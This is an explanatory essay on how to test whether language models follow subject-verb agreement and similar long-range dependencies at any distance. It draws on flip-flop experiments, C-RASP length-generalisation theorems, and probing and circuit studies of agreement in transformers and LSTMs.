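A model that makes no errors in 1,000 test items could still have an error rate of 0.3%, which would give it only a 5% chance of getting the next 1,000 items all right. To be confident that a model has a 99% chance of completing 1,000 steps, a tester needs to show that its error rate is below 0.001%, which takes about 300,000 items without an error.

Errors can compound over distance. A network might carry the subject's number forward from word to word, with a 0.1% chance of losing it at each word, and guess at random between singular and plural once it has lost it. At a distance of five words, this network is right 99.75% of the time, so it has a 61% chance of a perfect score on 200 pairs. Its accuracy falls to 95% at 100 words and 68% at 1,000 words.

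Transformers can attend directly to the subject, so in principle distance alone need not cause errors. A 2023 experiment tested whether they do this reliably.

### Remembering one bit

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, reduced long-range memory to the simplest task they could find. A flip-flop is an electronic circuit that stores one bit, a 0 or a 1. A flip-flop string is a sequence of instructions, each followed by a bit:

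- w (write) stores the bit that follows it;
- i (ignore) has no effect on the stored bit, whatever bit follows it;
- r (read) must be followed by the stored bit.

In "w 1 i 0 i 0 r 1", the last bit has to be 1 because the most recent write stored a 1. After "w 1 i 0 w 0 i 1 r", the next bit has to be 0.

The flip-flop task resembles subject-verb agreement without the grammar. The write corresponds to the subject and the read to the verb, and an ignored bit that differs from the stored one corresponds to an attractor. The flip-flop task is easier because the letters w and i mark which bits to store and which to ignore, while in English a model has to work out which noun is the subject.

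The training strings had 512 symbols, which makes 256 instructions. The first was always a write and the last always a read. Each of the others was an ignore with probability 80%, a write with probability 10% and a read with probability 10%. In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues trained and scored the models only on the bits that follow a read, since the other bits are random. They used three tests:

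| Test | Share of ignores | Strings | Reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 80% | 1,000 | 26,508 |
| Sparse | 98% | 100,000 | 353,875 |
| Dense | 10% | 3,000 | 345,781 |

The transformers made no errors on strings like the training data by the end of training, apart from a few runs that had not trained properly. By the 3/n rule, a model with no errors in 26,508 reads has an error rate below about 1 in 8,800 on such strings, if the reads are independent. But the transformers made scattered errors on the sparse strings, where the stored bit often has to last a long time, and on the dense strings, where it changes every few symbols.

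The first test was very unlikely to reveal the errors over long gaps. In the training distribution, the chance that none of the previous 100 instructions is a write is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, so the test contained on average less than one read with a gap that long. In the sparse strings, the chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, for any read that comes late enough in the string. Every string in the sparse test could also have appeared in training, but long gaps were much rarer there.

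The errors also varied from run to run, as they did among the 100 copies of BERT. Liu and colleagues trained their main 19-million-parameter transformer 500 times with different random seeds. Some runs did much better than others on the sparse and dense strings, and a single run could improve on them and then get worse while its score on familiar strings stayed flat.

An LSTM with only 133,000 parameters, trained on a twentieth as many strings, got every read right in all three tests, in all 100 runs. This fits the earlier finding that recurrent networks handled longer gaps but not deeper nesting, since flip-flop strings have no nesting. But every test string had 512 symbols, so the experiment tested gaps that were rare in training and did not test strings longer than those in training. Liu and colleagues note that recurrent models may still fail over extremely long gaps.

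They then trained more than 10,000 transformers while looking for a way to eliminate the errors. Adding sparse and dense strings to the training data worked best by far, and 6 of 25 runs produced no errors on any of the tests. But the models had then trained on those kinds of strings, so this result does not show that they would generalise to other rare strings. Larger models and more of the ordinary training data helped much less. Some other changes cut the error rate by a factor of ten or more, but none reliably removed errors on both sparse and dense strings.

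Liu and colleagues also tested five language models, the largest with 20 billion parameters, on an English version of the task. "Alice turns the light on" stood for a write instruction, "Bob eats a banana" stood for an ignore instruction, and the models had to complete "The light is turned". Larger models did better, but all five got worse as the text grew longer. These models are old, and the wording could cause mistakes unrelated to memory, so the result is only weak evidence that language models fail for the same reason as the small transformers.

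### Why transformers lose the bit

Liu and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can represent the task, using one attention head to find the most recent write. They also rule out the possibility that the models used only the last few symbols. Such a model would perform at chance on most sparse strings, where the transformers were mostly right, and would correctly handle short gaps in dense strings, where the transformers made errors.

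One likely cause is that attention gets diluted. An attention head gives every earlier position a score, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. A position whose score is 5 points higher than all the others gets e⁵, or about 148, times as much weight as each of them. Among 16 positions, it has 91% of the weight. Among 512 positions, it has only 23%, and the rest goes to positions that the head should ignore.

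Sharper attention would solve this problem but can cause another. If a head attends only to writes, all the writes match equally well, and it needs information about position to select the latest. Liu and colleagues prove that the head in a simplified one-layer transformer can attend strongly to the wrong position unless its weights meet an exact condition. In one trained model with sharpened attention, a head attended to a write near the start of the string instead of the most recent one.

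"Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling" counts any accuracy below 100% as a failure, a much stricter standard than is usual for language tests. The string always determines the right answer, so ambiguity can't excuse an error. The paper also treats flip-flops as components of longer computations, in which errors compound. An algorithm that reads its memory 1,000 times, with an error rate of 0.1% per read, will usually go wrong.

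This standard suits a claim that a model follows a rule without exception, but it is too strict as a test of whether a model has learned a grammatical rule, since people make performance errors too.

### Tasks that can be solved by counting

The best current theory of why transformers handle longer inputs on some tasks and not on others uses C-RASP, a small programming language for describing what transformers can compute. A C-RASP program counts the positions so far that meet some condition, then adds, subtracts and compares these counts. Attention is well suited to this because a head that weights all earlier positions equally computes the share that meet a condition.

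Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, give a program that checks whether brackets are balanced and nested at most four deep. At each position, it computes

height = (number of opening brackets so far) − (number of closing brackets so far)

The program accepts a string if the height stays between 0 and 4 and ends at 0. For "(()())" the heights are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 0, so the program accepts it. For "())(" they are 1, 0, −1 and 0. This string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but the program rejects it because of the −1. The same few lines of code work for a string of any length.

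Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that transformers generalise to longer inputs on any task that a C-RASP program can solve, if an idealised procedure selects the transformer. For each context length n, the candidates are the transformers that give exactly the right output on every input of up to n/2 symbols. The procedure selects one with nearly the lowest complexity penalty, which increases with the number of layers and heads, the size of the weights, the numerical precision and the strength of attention between distant positions. According to the theorem, once n is large enough, the selected transformer is also right on every input of up to n symbols.

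The theorem doesn't specify how large n has to be. It also doesn't cover ordinary training, which includes no such penalty and never uses every possible input. Huang and colleagues argue that the usual way of initialising a transformer's weights has a similar effect to the penalty on distant attention, but this is a tendency and not part of the proof.

C-RASP cannot express the flip-flop task for strings of every length. A C-RASP program can count the writes of 0 and of 1 in a string, but no combination of such counts shows which was written last. *Born a Transformer – Always a Transformer?* (2025) uses this to explain why the transformers of 2023 kept making errors on flip-flop strings, even though a transformer that solves the task exists. So a transformer that can represent a solution may still not learn one that works at every length.

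### A test on 125 languages

In formal language theory, a language is a set of strings. A regular language is one that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise by reading a string once from left to right. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) worked out exactly which regular languages have a C-RASP program and found an efficient procedure for deciding whether a given regular language has one.

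The researchers tested the theory on 125 regular languages. For each one, they trained small GPT-2-type transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. After each symbol, the model had to predict the state of the machine that recognises the language. The models had no positional encodings, which normally give a transformer the position of each symbol. They also put a separator after each symbol and asked for the prediction there, so that a model could not simply use the symbol in its current position.

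The models compared had all scored 100% on new strings of up to 50 symbols. On languages with a C-RASP program, accuracy stayed close to 100% far beyond that length. On languages without one, it fell rapidly, usually soon after 50 symbols. Whether a language had a C-RASP program therefore predicted accuracy at 500 symbols very well, while a perfect score at familiar lengths did not predict it.

Even languages that look almost the same can differ in this way. One language consists of strings built from the blocks *ab* and *bbaa*, and another of strings built from *ab* and *aabb*. Transformers trained on the two differed greatly in how well they handled longer strings. Only the language with *bbaa* has a C-RASP program, because the other contains a hidden flip-flop. After the first *a* of a block, a reader could be in either *ab* or *aabb*, but after *aab* the reader must be one letter from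 the end of *aabb*. From either position, reading *ba* leads to the first position and reading *baab* leads to the second. The two sequences therefore work like the instructions "write 0" and "write 1", and the current state depends on which came last.

For each language, Yang, Veseli and colleagues tried many combinations of model size and learning rate. Among the models with a perfect score at up to 50 symbols, they kept the one that did best on the longest strings. They then retrained it with new seeds until five runs had a perfect score at familiar lengths, or until they had tried 1,000 seeds. Their main results show the best of these runs. The successes therefore show what transformers can learn, not what a typical run learns. The failures are more convincing because even the best run failed.

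Transformers also sometimes fail in practice on tasks that a C-RASP program can solve. They are known to have trouble with parity, the task of deciding whether a string has an even number of *a*s. If strings are limited to 50 *a*s, a C-RASP program can solve the task by listing the even numbers from 0 to 50 as the permitted counts. The theory then predicts that transformers will succeed, but *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that they still fail.

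Their explanation is that the training data is too small. They prove an upper limit on how many training strings an ideal learner needs, and for this task the limit grows exponentially with the permitted number of *a*s. For the simpler task of checking whether a string has more than a given number of *a*s, the limit grows much more slowly, and transformers did much better. These upper limits fit the results, but they don't prove that the parity task needs so many strings.

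### How long the test strings must be

A tester would like to know a length N for which any model that is right on all strings of up to N symbols is also right on all longer strings. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that there is no general way to calculate such a length for C-RASP programs, even if the tester knows the program's size and the program nests its counting operations only two deep.

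The proof relies on the fact that no algorithm can decide, for every system of equations in whole numbers (such as x × y = z), whether it has a solution. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues showed how to turn any such system into a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the number of times each letter occurs in it solves the equations. If someone could calculate N, they could run the program on every string of up to N symbols. If it rejected all of them, they would know that it rejects every string and that the equations have no solution. Since no algorithm can decide this for every system, nobody can calculate N.

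The same result applies to transformers with two or more layers if the numerical precision inside attention can grow with the length of the input. Real computers use fixed precision, which makes the problem solvable. For transformers with fixed precision, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that N is at most exponential in the size of the model, and that it is that large in the worst case.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, expressed the limit in terms of a transformer's dimensions. They compare a student, the trained model, with a teacher, a transformer that follows the rule exactly. If the two give the same outputs on every string of up to C symbols, they give the same outputs on every string of any length. C is the smaller of two numbers:

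C₀ = r × (LₛDₛF^(dₛ+1) + LₜDₜF^(dₜ+1)) + 1

C₁ = the number of ways to choose V items from rLₛ + V

Here L is the number of layers, D is the number of values the model stores for each symbol, and d is the number of those values that each attention head handles. The subscripts s and t stand for the student and the teacher. F is how many different numbers the computer can represent, and V is how many different symbols the strings can contain. The value of r depends on the arithmetic. Once r copies of the same positive number are added, the total is too large to represent, so adding more copies makes no difference.

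Such a limit exists because these transformers can't lose information from the context as a string grows. Each position can attend to all earlier ones, and without positional encodings their distance makes no difference. New kinds of information can still appear, but counts stop mattering once they reach r, so only a limited number of changes can happen. C is an upper limit on that number. A string may contain many symbols that change nothing, but removing them doesn't alter the effect of the remaining symbols. So if student and teacher differ on any string, they also differ on some string of at most C symbols.

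For a tiny model, C is small enough to use. With one layer, two symbols and r = 4, C₁ is the number of ways to choose 2 items from 6, which is 15. There are 65,534 strings of 1 to 15 symbols, so a tester could check them all. If the student matched the teacher on every one, it would provably match at every length.

The tester doesn't have to check them all. Henry and colleagues also proved that if student and teacher differ on at most a fraction ε of random strings up to a certain length K, they differ on less than 3ε of random strings up to any greater length. With C = 15 and ε = 1%, a K of 65 is enough. By the 3/n rule, if the student makes no errors on 300 random strings of up to 65 symbols, the tester can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1% on such strings, and therefore below 3% at every greater length. A sample of short strings supports a conclusion about strings of any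 length here because a theorem about the model connects the two.

The length of the strings matters more than their number. In the worst case, a random string of 15 symbols has a 1 in 2¹⁵ (32,768) chance of going through all 15 changes, so most strings of that length give no information about the last change. At 30 symbols, the chance is at least one half. Similarly, when Henry and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on three families of artificial tasks, longer training strings often improved accuracy on very long inputs more than a larger number of short ones did.

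For a model of realistic size, C is too large to guide testing. In a transformer with 12 layers, 64 values per attention head, 16-bit numbers and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the factor F^(d+1) in C₀ is 65,536⁶⁵, or more than 10³¹³. Even if r had its lowest possible value of 2, C₁ would be about 10⁸⁹. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that the values of their limits are not yet realistic, and present the limits as predictions of how the required length grows with the model and the task. The lengths needed in practice may be far shorter.

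### From formal languages to English

Besides the size of C, there is another obstacle to certifying a trained model of English. The theorem of Henry and colleagues compares the trained model with a teacher that follows the rule exactly. Researchers can write such a teacher for an artificial language, but for English agreement they would have to build a transformer that finds the subject in every possible sentence, then show that the trained model gives exactly the same outputs. A language model's outputs also depend on meaning, style and facts, so they would not match those of a teacher that encoded only grammar, and the theorem would have to apply to the choice of verb form alone.

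It is also unclear whether the theorems cover agreement. Nested clauses work somewhat like brackets, because each subject opens a dependency that its verb closes. C-RASP can check brackets up to a fixed depth, but the fixed-precision transformers for which C exists can't do so for strings of every length. A rule that involves nesting may therefore have a guarantee whose length can't be calculated, or these transformers may be unable to follow it at every length. For such a rule, a claim about "any distance" can only mean any distance that occurs in practice.

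In running text, each new sentence has a new subject, and the verb should agree with that subject rather than with one from an earlier sentence. This makes a long text like a flip-flop string, in which only the latest write counts, and C-RASP can't express that task. The comparison is loose, because English has full stops and most verbs are close to their subjects, but it suggests that a model could be reliable on single sentences and still make occasional errors in a long document. Most grammatical tests would miss those errors.

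The theorems also assume a way of learning different from that of language models. Huang and colleagues' procedure uses every possible input up to a given length. Henry and colleagues assume a learner that fits its training examples perfectly, and their main result is for a learner that draws models at random until one fits. Language models are trained on only a sample of text, with few long dependencies, and never fit it perfectly. Random strings are also a poor substitute for English, since almost all random sequences of words are ungrammatical.

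Most of the results with explicit lengths also leave out positional encodings, which language models normally have. Henry and colleagues can add attention heads that see only nearby words, but this makes C larger. They describe rotary encodings, which are common in current language models, as harder to analyse. Vocabulary is a further difficulty, because the agreement rule has to hold for rare and unlikely words too. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C\*-RASP, a related language with a similar guarantee for training in which the vocabulary grows as well as the length. That guarantee also depends on an idealised learner.

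More modestly, researchers can use the theory to predict which parts of grammar models may fail to generalise to longer sentences. A researcher could write an artificial grammar with English-like agreement, work out whether it has a C-RASP program, and train transformers on its short sentences to see whether they handle longer ones. Success would make it more plausible that a model of English can learn the rule at lengths that are rare in its training text, but would not show that a particular model has done so. To claim that a model handles agreement across 40 words, a tester would still need sentences in which 40 words separate the subject from the verb.

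## What evidence from inside a model adds

No test can include sentences of every length, but a tester who knew the procedure a model uses to choose verbs could predict what it would do with sentences longer than those tested. Researchers look for that procedure with three methods, which support different conclusions.

- Probing trains a small classifier, the probe, on a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute for each word. If the probe can tell from them whether the subject was singular or plural, the model encodes that information in a readable form. It may still not use it.
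- Attribution divides the score of a prediction among the words of the input. It estimates how far each word pushed the model towards "are" or "is", given some rule for sharing out the credit.
- Intervention changes activations and measures the effect on the prediction. Only this method tests directly whether a component causes the model's choice, and the result covers only the sentences in the experiment.

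### The words behind an LSTM's choices

Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, uses the example of a worker with two jobs to explain one rule for dividing credit. If the jobs pay 30,000 and 10,000 before tax and the worker keeps 32,000 after tax (invented figures), the rule divides the 32,000 in proportion to the pre-tax pay, crediting 24,000 to the first job and 8,000 to the second. The method starts from the difference between the scores of the two verb forms and applies this rule backwards through the network, until each input word has a relevance score, which can be positive or negative.

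Hao applied it to the best English LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues, using Marvin and Linzen's sentence types. The table shows how often the model chose the right verb, and how often the subject or the other noun had the highest relevance of any word.

| Sentence type | Right verb | Subject largest | Other noun largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The manager that the skater admires" | 90% | 54% | 23% |
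| "The customer that hates the dancer laughs" | 87% | 46% | 21% |
| "The surgeon in front of the ministers laughs" | 84% | 32% | 28% |
| "The officers that the parents hate laugh" | 69% | 16% | 22% |

Across ten sentence types, the model was more accurate on those where the subject more often had the largest relevance (a correlation of 0.65). Hao concludes that the LSTM usually matched the verb to its true subject, except when an object relative clause separated them, as in the last row. In those sentences, the other noun had more relevance than the subject on average, even when the model chose the right verb, so Hao attributes the model's modest success to spurious cues.

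The conclusion about the other sentences is less secure than it sounds. With only ten sentence types, a correlation of 0.65 is barely significant. In the sentences about surgeons, the subject had the highest relevance only slightly more often than the other noun did. The word "the" often had as much relevance as the noun after it, although "the" doesn't show whether that noun is singular or plural.

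The LSTM could also use a legitimate cue other than the subject to choose the verb's number. In "The senator knows many different foreign languages and is twenty three years old", it took the number largely from "knows", which has the same subject as "is". It got 81% of such sentences right, although six words separate "senator" from "is" and only four separate "officers" from "laugh". Hao suggests that depth was harder for the model than distance, but the extra cue from "knows" may explain part of the difference. The templates contain no very long dependencies.

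### What a probe can read at a distance

Some probes try to recover a sentence's whole structure. In "The author near the pilot laughs", one grammatical link joins "author" to "laughs" and another joins "pilot" to "author", so "pilot" is two links from "laughs". A structural probe learns a matrix B for which

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations for the two words. It then connects the words in the way that gives the smallest total distance.

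Diego-Simón and colleagues found that distance lowered the accuracy of such probes more than depth did, while word predictability had little effect. If probes directly measured what a model knows, this would suggest that models handle long-range agreement poorly.

But a second kind of probe, which used the same models' activations and also learned the direction and type of each link, lost accuracy more slowly as links got longer. The activations therefore contained information about longer links that the simpler probe missed, so the simpler probe's limits caused part of its drop in accuracy. We can't tell from its accuracy alone how much of the drop is due to the model.

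### Structure that a model encodes but does not use

The opposite error is to assume that a model uses any information a probe can read from it. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, tested sentences in which the second verb has no stated subject. The person who is to leave is Mary in "John told Mary to leave" but John in "John promised Mary to leave", so choosing the nearest noun gives the right subject only for "told".

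Qwen3-14B Instruct had to choose between two paraphrases of each sentence. It chose correctly for 95.8% of sentences like the one with "told" but only 58.3% of those like the one with "promised". A probe on its activations scored 100% on both, so the model encoded who was to leave but often failed to use this in its answers. The probe also worked for verbs left out of its training, so it had not just memorised that "promise" goes with the first noun. In the six smaller models, the probes did depend on recognising the verb, so similar gaps between probe scores and answers are much weaker evidence that those models encoded who was to leave.

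The test has only 24 sentences of each type, in three languages, and a model that guessed would score 58.3% or more about a quarter of the time. The probe's score is also the best from many layers and settings. Still, an intervention supports the distinction between encoding and use. In instruction-tuned models, pushing the activations along the direction the probe found had no effect, but copying in activations at a later layer raised accuracy on the "promised" type by 37 points.

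Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, show that the effect of an intervention depends heavily on where it takes place. They trained small transformers on strings with twenty or more kinds of brackets, where the model has to close the most recently opened bracket first. Probes could partly read nesting depth and structural distance from the activations, but removing the few directions that encoded them hardly changed accuracy. But blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on pairs at least ten positions apart by 97 points, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1.4.

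Despite this result, the models seem to have used depth and distance to direct attention, after which they no longer needed the information. When the researchers removed the same directions from the vectors that determine attention, the share of attention on the correct bracket fell by 78 to 89 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues repeated the experiment on subject-verb agreement. A small transformer scored over 99% with zero to three prepositional phrases between subject and verb. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject reduced its accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. In the fourth, two layers were involved and the researchers had to block both. This is good evidence that these models retrieved the subject's number, but they had been trained only on such sentences.

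### Components shared by different kinds of agreement

Larger models learn many constructions at once and may use the same components for several. To test this, Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared the most responsive 1% of units for each BLiMP set, in models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. When they split a set in half, 63% to 95% of the units identified with one half were also identified with the other, compared with 1% expected by chance.

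Sets testing different kinds of agreement, such as subject-verb agreement and the agreement of words like "these" with their nouns, shared 15% to 23% of their units with each other on average, but only 6% to 8% with sets testing other phenomena. Results in Russian and Chinese were similar.

It is less clear how much of this overlap concerns grammar. When the researchers swapped a noun or verb for another, changing the meaning but not the grammar, the units that responded overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, not far below the 15%. The effect of switching units off also varied widely, from an average loss of 0.8 points in DeepSeek to 20.9 in Gemma. The overlap is a correlation, so to show that the shared units matter, researchers would have to switch off the units for one kind of agreement and test another.

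Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) come closer to a causal account in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. In the billion-parameter model Pythia-1b, they isolated 18 neurons and one attention head that handle most of subject-verb agreement. Ten neurons process the subject's number, the head carries it to the last word before the verb, and the other eight neurons turn it into a preference for one verb form.

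They measured the preference as a gap, G, the average of log(p(is)/p(are)). After a singular subject, as in "The key to the cabinet", G was 3.48, and after a plural one it was −3.48. Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages reduced the gap to 0.76. Copying them from the plural sentence into the singular one changed it to −2.29. This gives two scores:

necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%

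sufficiency = (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%

Disabling a circuit with a necessity of 100% would remove the preference entirely. A circuit with a sufficiency of 100% would have the same effect as changing the subject.

Yao and colleagues found the circuit using only sentences with prepositional phrases, yet it scored about as high on agreement across relative clauses. On natural sentences from Wikipedia, its scores were 73% and 82%. But the circuit failed on templates with an added adverb. It is also incomplete, since at least one other head carries some of the information.

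The mechanism also changed during training. Pythia-1b reached 99% accuracy within the first 2% of its training, using mainly two heads, but later used mainly a different one. None of the ten smaller models in the study kept the same three leading heads to the end of training. A test score can therefore stay steady while the mechanism behind it changes.

### Fillers and gaps

Agreement is one kind of long-range dependency. Another links a filler, such as "who", to a gap, where a noun would otherwise be. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", "who" is the object of "liked", so the sentence can end there. With "that" instead of "who", the sentence needs an object after "liked", such as "her".

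*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) used activation patching to study seven constructions of this kind. This method copies a component's activations from one sentence of a pair into the other. If the prediction moves from "her" towards a full stop, that component carries information about the filler. In Pythia 1B, the same few attention heads carried this information in all seven constructions.

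Two comparisons make the result more convincing. Sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" require a model to connect words over a similar distance, but they produced a different pattern, so the heads don't simply carry every kind of information that far. The researchers also found no single mechanism for words like "any" and "ever", so their method doesn't always find a shared mechanism.

They then amplified three of the heads. Accuracy rose or held steady on BLiMP's filler-gap sets. It also rose on subject-verb agreement, but only where a phrase or clause with another noun came before the verb. None of the three is the head that carries number in the circuit Yao and colleagues found in the same model. For agreement, the model may therefore use one head to carry the number and benefit from others that track structure.

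Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, tested a much smaller model, trained on 100 million words, which is roughly how many a child hears by the age of 12. They trained an intervention to find one direction in the activations that signals a filler. They then tried a direction learned from questions ("What did the student read?") on sentences with the object moved to the front ("The book, the author read"), and the reverse. The directions worked across constructions, but less well than within one. On the paper's log-odds scale, a direction learned from questions had an effect of 10.6 on other questions and 6.2 on sentences with fronted objects. Effects were also stronger when both sentences involved people or both involved things.

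This suggests a mechanism that is partly shared and partly tied to particular constructions. But Kumon and Yanaka found that the same type of trained intervention can overfit, working on familiar words and templates but not on new ones. Some of the apparent specificity may therefore come from the method. As a useful check, *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) repeats the procedure with arbitrary words as the target outputs, since an intervention that generalises to those too is not specific to grammar.

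### Does a shared mechanism work at any distance?

There is a reasonable case that the model's handling of agreement generalises over long distances. It uses the same components for agreement in different constructions, which would be unlikely if it had learned a separate method for each. The agreement circuit also works in constructions that researchers did not use to find it. And attention can connect a verb directly to its subject, however many words lie between them.

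The case against is that a model can use the same mechanism across constructions even if that mechanism fails at long distances. Suppose one mechanism works at any distance and another only up to ten words. If both serve every construction, experiments on sentences with five-word gaps would find the same sharing for each, so we couldn't tell from the sharing which one a model has. A shortcut can be shared too, since matching the verb to the nearest noun needs the same components in every construction.

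The objection is stronger on present evidence. Kryvosheieva and colleagues leave long-distance dependencies to future work, and the other studies of shared mechanisms used mostly short templates. The circuit's failure with an added adverb is a specific reason for caution, because adding adverbs is one of the simplest ways to increase distance without adding nouns or clauses. The adverb may have caused the failure by changing the last word before the verb rather than by increasing the distance, and only a test with several distances could separate the two.

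### An intervention to repeat at longer distances

The most informative experiment would take the components identified in short sentences and copy their activations between singular and plural versions of longer ones. The tester could place 5, 10, 20 and 40 words between subject and verb, keeping the nouns and nesting the same. Searching for new components at each distance would not test whether the original ones still control the verb's number.

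Suppose accuracy stays level as the distance grows. If the copied activations still switch the verb between singular and plural, the same mechanism works at every distance tested. If they no longer have much effect, another mechanism has taken over, and what researchers learned from short sentences doesn't apply to long ones. The tester should also copy the activations of the intervening noun, because if that switches the verb, the model is relying on the wrong word.

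If accuracy falls on long sentences, the tester can copy the attention head's output from a short sentence into a long one. If the model then produces the right verb, the later neurons still work and the information about grammatical number was lost before it reached them.

The gap G matters as much as the percentages. Suppose copying changes G from 3.5 to −2.3 at five words, and from 0.7 to −0.46 at forty words. Sufficiency is 83% in both cases, but the model's preference at forty words is only a fifth as strong.

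Parts of this design already exist. *Learning from Context* reports an experiment that changes the subject in the input, with 128 templates at each distance above one word. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes an intervention on a single direction for grammatical number in models with up to 32 billion parameters. The remaining step is to combine the two by changing internal activations at increasing distances.

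The tester could also use such an experiment to predict behaviour beyond the distances tested. The head's attention to the subject may become diluted as the text grows. If its score for the subject is always 5 points higher than for any other position, the subject's share of the weight falls to half once the context, including all earlier text, reaches about 150 tokens. If the model needs at least half the weight on the subject to choose the right verb, errors should begin near that length. The tester could check this with contexts of 100 and 200 tokens. Errors that appeared where predicted would support a claim about untested lengths, which accuracy on shorter sentences could not do.
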